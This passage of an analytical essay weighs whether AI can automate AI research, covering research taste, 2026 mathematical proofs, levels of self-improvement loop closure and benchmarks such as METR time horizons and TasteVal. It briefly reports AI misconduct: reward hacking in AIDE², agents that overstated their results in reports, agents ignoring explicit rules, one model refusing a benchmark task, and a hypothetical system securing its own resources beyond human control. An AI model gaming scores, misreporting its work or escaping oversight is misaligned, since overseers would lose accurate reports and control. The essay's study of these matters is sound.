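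The conditions are hard to meet, though. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots, so adding copies will not produce a necessary idea that none of them can think of. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Copies may also duplicate one another's work, and some problems have steps that must be done in order, which leaves extra workers idle until the previous step is complete.

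Running more copies also leaves less compute for experiments, because both use the same supply of chips. The best reply is that researchers with plenty of time to think could choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. But that requires good judgement, which average copies may lack.

### Research taste

Researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste", the ability to tell, before doing the work, which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Fifteen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished some form of it from the ability to carry out research, and they often expected it to be harder to automate. Some said that AI lacks creativity. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce thousands of ideas but it is hard to find the few good ones.

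A doctoral student in the study explained why this might be so hard. Most research ideas are mediocre, and a few are very valuable. Human experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and a model trained on existing work tends to learn what is typical rather than what is exceptional.

Using more AI systems does little to make up for poor judgment about which ideas are worth trying. Suppose that a large team of AI systems proposes 10,000 changes to a training method, and 10 of them are real improvements. The team tests every change in a small model. The test approves all 10 but also wrongly approves 5 percent of the others, or about 500, so only about 2 percent of the approved changes are real improvements. If the errors are random, repeating the test on the approved changes cuts the false approvals to about 25, and repeating it again cuts them to about one, though each repeat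 uses more compute. But repeating the test won't filter out a change that helps small models and does nothing for large ones, because it will pass every time.

There are good reasons to doubt that taste is a permanent barrier. Human researchers are often wrong about which ideas will work, so AI systems need only match an imperfect standard. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

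AI progress may also require less inspiration than the word "taste" suggests. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen steadily, by roughly threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues attribute this mostly to many small improvements that add up, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Persistent AI systems with ordinary taste could find many of those small improvements, but they might eventually run out of ways to improve the current approach without finding a new one.

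### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of what AI can do at the top of one field without being equally good at everything. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof-checkers.

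Six months of major results in mathematics culminated in the Riemann proof. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in September it solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Experts had not expected the Riemann proof, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

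At the time, AI systems still failed at work that looked easier. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The Riemann proof, too, was partly the work of a human. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says he had secretly meant to attack the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He found a promising combination of two ideas in a simplified setting, guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem, and then watched as Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This looks a lot like a division of labour between taste and execution, with the human choosing the direction and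 the AI doing most of what followed.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that AGI has not arrived, because AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. The conclusion may be right, but the argument is weak. Almost no human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, even with a guide, so the standard is far above any ordinary definition of AGI. The months of guidance are much better evidence that this piece of research did not run without people.

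AI has produced new mathematics with less direction. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found another new result as a by-product. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

### What carries over to AI research

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He is probably right about parts of AI research. For example, a computer can find out in minutes whether a program designed to keep chips busier runs faster. Like mathematics, this kind of work suits large numbers of AI systems, because thousands of attempts can fail with little harm and a reliable check picks out the one that succeeds.

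According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations in September because the proof checker Lean had not finished verifying it. A research team deciding on its next big training run has no equivalent of Lean. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. A failed proof attempt wastes only the compute used to produce it, while a failed training experiment may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

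Mathematicians had also identified the Riemann hypothesis as important long before AI existed. Proving it required a great deal of judgement about methods but none about whether the question was worth asking. AI researchers constantly have to decide which questions are worth asking, usually without a century and a half of discussion to help them.

AI research is easier than mathematics in one respect. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians find this unsatisfying because they want explanations. An AI company can profit from a better training method that no one understands, although without an explanation it is harder to predict whether the method will still work in the next, larger model.

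The proofs therefore support the prediction that AI will first automate the AI research jobs with quick, reliable checks, and may do them at a superhuman level while people still choose the larger bets. The proofs are weaker evidence about those bets. But experts misjudged the Riemann hypothesis badly, which is a reason not to be confident that any particular ability will remain exclusive to humans for decades.

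### The claim without AGI

The claim about self-improvement can do without the term "AGI" altogether:

> If a developer's AI systems can together do every job in AI R&D at least as well as the people who now do it, and the developer can afford to run them, the systems can build better successors without human labour.

People who work in AI research already produce better AI every year, so systems that did all of their jobs equally well, with the same chips and data, should be able to do the same. A team of specialised systems could do all of those jobs that well without any member being AGI, and a single AGI with average talents might not do them well enough.

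"Every job" is stricter than necessary, because great strength in one job can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer whose experiments cost very little could tolerate systems that are rather poor at choosing which ones to run. But where no such substitution is possible, people are needed until the system's weakest ability is good enough. A system that proves famous theorems would still need a person to choose its experiments if it could not choose them well itself.

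## What counts as self-improvement, and how much of it runs without people

People apply the label "self-improving" to a chatbot that rereads its essay and fixes a mistake, to an agent that rewrites its own memory, and to a company that uses one model to train the next. To tell such cases apart, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by loop closure, the degree to which the improvement cycle runs without human decisions.

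### What the system improves

A system can improve any of five things:

- Its answers. The model drafts, criticises and revises, but the gain disappears when the task ends.
- Its scaffold. The agent rewrites its instructions, tools or memory, and the changes carry over to later tasks.
- Its weights. The model generates material for its own training, for example by attempting many problems and then training on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
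- Its evaluator, meaning the tests, graders or written criteria that define "better".
- The research process. The system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and finds new methods of building AI.

Chen and colleagues group answers and scaffolds together because improvements to both happen while the system is in use. They are worth separating, though, because a revised answer leaves nothing for the next round of improvement to build on.

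A self-improvement loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, so the evaluator limits the rest of the loop. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by software tests, models acting as judges, and a model's own confidence. In a study they describe, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of real change per round fell by 55 percent. A single outside check in the third round was enough to raise it again.

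Genewein and colleagues group the ways AI could improve itself by mechanism, using human evolution as an analogy. AI can write better code and designs for its successors, which corresponds to genetic change. It can produce data, such as proofs, software tools and worked reasoning, for later systems to learn from, as people learn from textbooks. Groups of agents can also divide the labour, as Einstein could work on general relativity because other people grew his food, and the resources they save by specialising can support a larger group. The division of labour is the least certain route, because today's "specialists" are often one model with different instructions, and much of the gain comes from working in parallel.

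Repeating an improvement does not make it recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. Recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's original sense requires I itself to get better, and according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system has convincingly done this.

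Tests for "self" also vary in strictness. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) excludes any system in which one agent improves another. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a census of self-improving systems, uses a looser test. It requires only that a system use evidence from its own runs to change its own data, scaffold or weights, that the next round start from the changed version, and that someone report a benchmark result.

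### Who checks the improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of human involvement in self-improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as test results selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the second group. The most advanced work may not, since companies publish only part of what they do.

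A closed loop can still have a goal that people chose. The scale covers who checks a change against the goal, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover whether the goal is still the right one. The boundary between the top two degrees is also blurry. If an agent runs for eight days without interruption, the loop is closed during that time, but people then read the results and decide what to do with them.

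### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The theoretical ideal is the Gödel machine, a program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 that searches for proofs about itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that it rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility, a probability-weighted measure of success at its goal. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, so it would be recursive in the strictest sense. It would need no human involvement after its designer supplied the initial goal.

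No one has built a practical Gödel machine. Genewein and colleagues note that it would need complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ordinary problem for today's coding agents. A new testing tool, for example, should help an agent but might confuse it. Nobody can prove in advance which will happen, but the tool is easy enough to try.

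The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The program then runs the new version on a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20 percent at the start. It had gained more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best.

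The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parent agents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues chose the goal and monitored the run, which took about two weeks. They also tested a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, and its gains soon tapered off. This is decent evidence that the better agents were also better at rewriting. But the choice of task made that likely, because editing an agent's code is a coding task, and getting better at an unrelated task such as poetry would not help an agent edit itself.

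The company Weco, which sells automated code optimisation, reported a related system called AIDE² in September 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, all work for Weco, so this is a vendor's account of its own technology. AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve some code within a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it earns a higher grade. The grade of an agent *a* on *T* tasks is

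g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(xₜ),

where xₜ is the solution the agent hands in for task *t*, and rₜ(xₜ) is that solution's score on private data. The research agent never sees these scores, which makes them harder to game, and the fixed budget stops it from raising its grade by spending more.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a field absent from the selection tasks. On a separate family of tasks, reward hacking (raising a score without achieving the intended result) fell from 55 to 32 percent. Of two further runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

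People fixed the models, tasks, budgets, selection rule and rewriter. Throughout the main run, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, using a stronger model than the agents it rewrote used. Each round built on the last, so AIDE² passes the census's looser test, but the improved agents did not improve themselves. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues had one of the new agents do the rewriting. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was a better rewriter than the human-built agent.

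### Why scaffold improvements level off

A scaffold can help a model use its abilities and give it new tools, but every decision still comes from the same weights. Suppose a model could solve 60 percent of a benchmark with the best possible scaffold, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. Starting from 20 percent, its scores would be 30, 37.5, about 43, about 47 and so on, without ever passing 60. Real loops are less regular, but their gains also tend to shrink because they fix the most obvious faults first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits their system.

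A fixed test also limits improvement. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can measure. Random variation makes this worse. If a change adds one point but scores vary by two points between runs, the loop will often discard a good change or keep a bad one. Chen and colleagues describe the Cambridge group's answer, which is to let the evaluator improve along with the agent. This removes the fixed limit, but then something has to check the evaluator.

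Models are also bad at writing some parts of a scaffold. Chen and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, which tests the procedures that agents load for particular jobs. Procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by models made no measurable difference.

A better model can raise the highest score a system can reach, and earlier improvements to the scaffold can still help. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5 percent and the original scaffold 19 percent. But a loop that only edits scaffolds depends on someone else to supply the better model. To go further without outside help, it would have to change the model's weights.

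### Loops that reach the model

Karpathy's *autoresearch* program comes closer to changing a model's weights, because its agent edits the code that trains a model. In one two-day run on a single chip, the agent did about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy chose the goal and the measure of success. Weco uses "autoresearch" similarly, for a loop that runs "against a goal you set, without a person in every cycle". But the small model that *autoresearch* trains never replaces the agent doing the experiments, so the agent doesn't improve.

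Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to a full loop of self-improvement. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model builds on the best versions. People supply the problem and the evaluator. According to Chen and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found faster matrix-multiplication routines, better ways to schedule work in data centres and simpler chip circuits, all of which fed back into Google's AI infrastructure. These gains can make later models cheaper to train and run, although people still decide how to use them.

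Of the systems Chen and colleagues describe, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop. It post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters over several weeks and four rounds, proposing changes to the data and training recipe, launching the runs, reading the evaluations and deciding what to keep. People set the objective and the range of possible changes but took no part in the loop. The system scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its candidates were setting records on its development metric without doing better on the external one. It then revised its search policy to treat high scores on the development metric as evidence against a candidate.

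OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*. OpenAI said the model had been instrumental in creating itself, because staff had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The model gave real help, but staff still directed the project. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI's remark that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, but notes that agents that answer engineers' requests are far from agents that manage the entire endeavour.

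| System | What it improves | Loop closure | Does the improved system make the next improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its own code | Closed, in theory | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Human on the loop | Yes |
| AIDE² | Scaffold | Closed during a run | Not in the main run |
| *autoresearch* | Training code for a small model | Closed during a run | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and chip designs | Human on the loop | Indirectly, through better infrastructure |
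| A-Evolve-Training | Weights, through data and training recipe | Closed during a run | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Its own training and deployment | Human in the loop | Partly; early versions helped staff to finish the model |

People chose the goal in every row, and even the Gödel machine would start with one from its designer.

### Whether there is a "self"

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. An improvement loop needs something to generate a signal about what is better and something to change that signal. Salvaggio argues that today's models cannot generate equally good signals for every layer of their own design. A loop also needs variety, which copies of one model cannot easily supply. Salvaggio compares a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise.

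Genewein and colleagues use the "self" in "self-improvement" in a "purely structural" sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, much as people speak of a self-regulating boiler. They would be equally happy with the term "recursive auto-improvement". This usage doesn't require a model to have a sense of identity, or a successor to be the same individual as its predecessor.

This reply answers the philosophical worry but not Salvaggio's practical one, which depends on what counts as the system. If the system is all of Weco, a company is using its product to improve that product. If it is only the research agent, something outside the agent did the improving. Similarly, an AI company improves itself all the time if its staff count as part of the system. The claim about AGI excludes the staff, so the machines alone must include everything the loop needs.

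Salvaggio's microphone illustrates a loop that receives no outside information, but a loop can run without people and still receive outside information. Speed tests and proof checkers supply it automatically. A-Evolve-Training corrected its misleading metric because it could compare the metric with an outside score. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops without outside information tend to degrade, but nobody has established how much is needed to prevent this. It is also unknown whether machines could get enough on their own for a task like choosing research directions.

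### A scale of human involvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. People wrote all the code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, then worked with agents that edited whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves. Anthropic gives no date for this and states, "We are not there yet". A scale for the full claim that AGI would improve itself without human intervention needs stages beyond this one, because agents that train their successors might still depend on people for their goals and chips.

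| Level | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Supplies code or ideas on request | Nearly everything |
| 2. Delegate | Completes whole tasks | Choose each task and review each result |
| 3. Supervised loop | Runs many rounds towards a set goal | Choose the goal and the test, audit results, decide what to use |
| 4. Closed loop | Also approves and applies its own changes | Set the overall objective and supply resources |
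| 5. Self-directed research | Also chooses its goals and evaluators | Supply money, chips and permission |
| 6. No human at any step | Also secures its own resources and authority | Nothing |

Judging by the published evidence, most current work is at levels 2 and 3. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line. Anthropic says its engineers supply the goal but no longer the method. In one of its safety projects, agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A-Evolve-Training reached level 4, but only for one post-training job.

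To work without people at the higher levels, a system would have to choose its own goals, which includes deciding what counts as better and recognising when a question is no longer worth pursuing. To check results, it would need evaluators that stay reliable without human repair, even as its successors become too capable for the old tests. For a full training run, it would need authority over thousands of chips for months, including the authority to abandon a run that was going badly. It would also need the access rights to install the finished model as the next researcher, or the loop would stop once the successor was built.

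Someone also has to pay for the computing power. Amazon announced that Recursive, a company working on self-improving AI, had signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business. An AI system could perhaps earn that much by selling its services, but it would need access to the money and a supplier willing to deal with it. A software loop could run for some time on existing chips, but adding more chips or replacing failed ones would require factories, power plants and repair crews. Level 6 would therefore depend on robots and supply chains as well as research.

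Permission is easier to provide, because people can give it in advance. A company's board could approve a year's budget in January and let the system run until December. No one would intervene during that year, though people would have authorised all of it. They could still refuse the next budget if they had kept enough oversight to know what it would fund. "Without human intervention" can therefore mean that the work needs no people or that people choose not to interfere, both of which are compatible with human control, or it can mean that people are no longer able to interfere.

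*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes building AI to do research with people rather than aiming for self-improvement without human involvement, on the grounds that this would speed up progress and let people steer it. A developer that followed this advice would have to accept whatever delay human decisions caused.

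## How well AI systems do AI research in tests

How far an AI system could move up that scale depends on how well it does research without help. Several groups have tested this under controlled conditions, on tasks ranging from programs that a computer can score in seconds to questions that took human teams months. AI agents now match or beat experts at much of the work that a computer can score, but they still fail at most of the work in which the researcher also has to decide what a good answer would look like.

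### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.
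2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, then reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The figures that Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, imply a *k* of about 0.6. On that curve, Astra would reach 90 percent only on tasks of about 18 minutes. A model can therefore have a very long horizon and still fail fairly often at short jobs.

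The name misleads people in other ways too. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance at every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each.

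METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when measured only from 2023 and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

METR published new results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is more than three times the 12 hours Huxiu reported. Both figures describe Astra, so unless one of the reports got its number wrong, the difference must come from the tasks, the scaffold or the statistics.

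METR's January 2026 set of tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest agents precisely. To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and few were left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress at the recent pace. METR later labeled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

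Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Cotra thought that estimate was much too low, even without taking the 12-hour figure literally.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. For example, counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 percent. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the growth rate could be wrong as well.

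Equal doublings of the time horizon may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Someone who reads the straight line on METR's chart as steady improvement will underestimate the later gains.

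The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble most real work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions so that newcomers can attempt them, and a program can score the results. METR itself warns that most jobs are messier and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

### Improving a number

METR's RE-Bench (2024), an early test of actual AI research, compared AI agents of the time with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning tasks. The agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had eight or more.

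PostTrainBench covers a larger part of the pipeline. An agent receives a model that has only been pretrained and has to do the post-training itself. In the published results, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent across a set of tests, while the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1 percent. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions when they had a single clear target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to score 89 percent on a test of using software functions, against 67 percent for Google's own version. This comparison slightly favors the agent, since Google was training a model for general use and the agent only had to raise one score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also dates from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

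In a speedrun, an even simpler test, the contestant tries to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, describes a speedrun with a small image classifier. Claude Fable improved the best known recipe. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, so they started from an older record and mostly shortened training, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Such tuning is useful but adds no new idea. Fable's run suggests that newer models can do more than tune, at least when they can time every attempt.

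Results in such tests depend a good deal on how much time and computing power the AI gets. An agent that looks mediocre after a day may only have run out of time to learn from its failures. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models to improve a small language model's optimiser (the rule that adjusts its weights). Some attempts lasted eight days and used eight high-end chips each, whereas a similar test by OpenAI used one chip for less than a day.

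Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, worked on a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this by letting a weak model label the training data for a stronger one, then measuring how much of the stronger model's ability survives the bad labels. The usual score is

(P − W) / (S − W),

where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *P* is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If these are 60, 80 and 75 percent, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

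Chan and colleagues cite the project as a case in which AI systems autonomously found better solutions than human experts. The problem is a real research problem, and nobody told the agents which methods to try. It also suits agents unusually well, because they can measure whether an idea worked with a single number. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's own fellowship programme, uses the project as its example of safety research that is fairly easy to measure, and contrasts it with questions such as whether a model is being deceptive. A method that agents have tuned to a few datasets may also fail on others.

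### Choosing experiments

In all these tests, an agent can make up for poor ideas with fast programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments and interprets their results but cannot run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment on a single H100 (a chip widely used for AI training) and reports back. The Researcher has 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time to get the best score it can on data it never sees.

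The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, training language models, predicting human preferences and hardening models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn built them from scratch and have kept them secret. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, then took the Researcher's place. The experts had the same Coder and budgets, but no AI help in planning experiments or interpreting the results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

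The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach it.

Two attempts seldom end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. They count the lower-scoring attempt as having used its whole time budget. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model passes 1 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours at a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They combine results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

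Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of 20 models with a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts is probably real but could be small. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone only lowers its multiplier to 2.25. Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval, from 0.76 to 3.81, is too wide to show whether it beat the experts.

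The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of the final result, ignoring how much compute the model used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows once the easy gains are gone. A small improvement can then take twice the compute, so a researcher who works twice as fast may finish with only a slightly better score.

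A multiplier of 2 is still very valuable to a company short of chips. It is worth about as much as chips that run every experiment twice as fast. Having twice as many chips is slightly different, because the team could run more experiments at once but wouldn't get more rounds of learning from the results.

*TasteVal* measures only part of research taste, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. They chose the problem, the data and the score in advance, and they picked tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. Each task also had an average of three experts, so one more very good expert could have raised the baseline noticeably.

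### Writing a paper that reviewers accept

The AI Scientist, which its developers described in Nature in March 2026, proposes a research question, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a manuscript. The developers, led by the Japanese company Sakana AI, submitted three of these manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review.

The acceptance was a milestone of a kind, since no person had written any of the paper. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which is about right. Workshops are partly meant for preliminary work, and they generally accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference. Reviewers read the manuscript but rarely rerun the experiments, so their approval is evidence that the paper was plausible and clear, but much weaker evidence that its finding was true. Three submissions, of which one was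 accepted, are also too few to estimate how often the system succeeds.

Passing peer review is an odd target for self-improvement, because a paper can be publishable without helping an AI company improve its next model.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI's test of whether an AI agent can discover a technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and the agent has never seen. The human technique in this round was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The score is the improvement from the agent's method as a share of the improvement from SDPO. If SDPO raised a model's accuracy by 20 points and the agent's method raised it by 3, the agent would score 15 percent.

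GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, at 15 percent, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. Both ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and both wrote reports that overstated their results.

Epoch also tried two newer models whose training had already included the method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Because these models already had the central idea, their scores are weak evidence about the ability to invent one. The scores do suggest that part of the difficulty is getting a known idea to work, since otherwise the newer models should have matched SDPO easily.

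The test used only one technique, SDPO, which is a small sample. SDPO is also a high standard, because for every method like it that worked, researchers have tried many that failed. Epoch did not give a group of human experts the same brief and budget, and most of them might well have failed too. The test shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on request, but it does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

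### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, let agents decide how to approach a research question. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars to answer these questions and write their own papers, which the original researchers reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. According to R&D World, the agents in the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

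The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors rejected both papers outright. The logs show what went wrong:

- The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that.
- Their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had.
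- They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.
- Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it up.

The human authors had worked on their questions for months and the agents had six days. But an agent that stops early with unspent budget has failed to notice that its work isn't good enough yet, so a lack of resources doesn't explain its failure.

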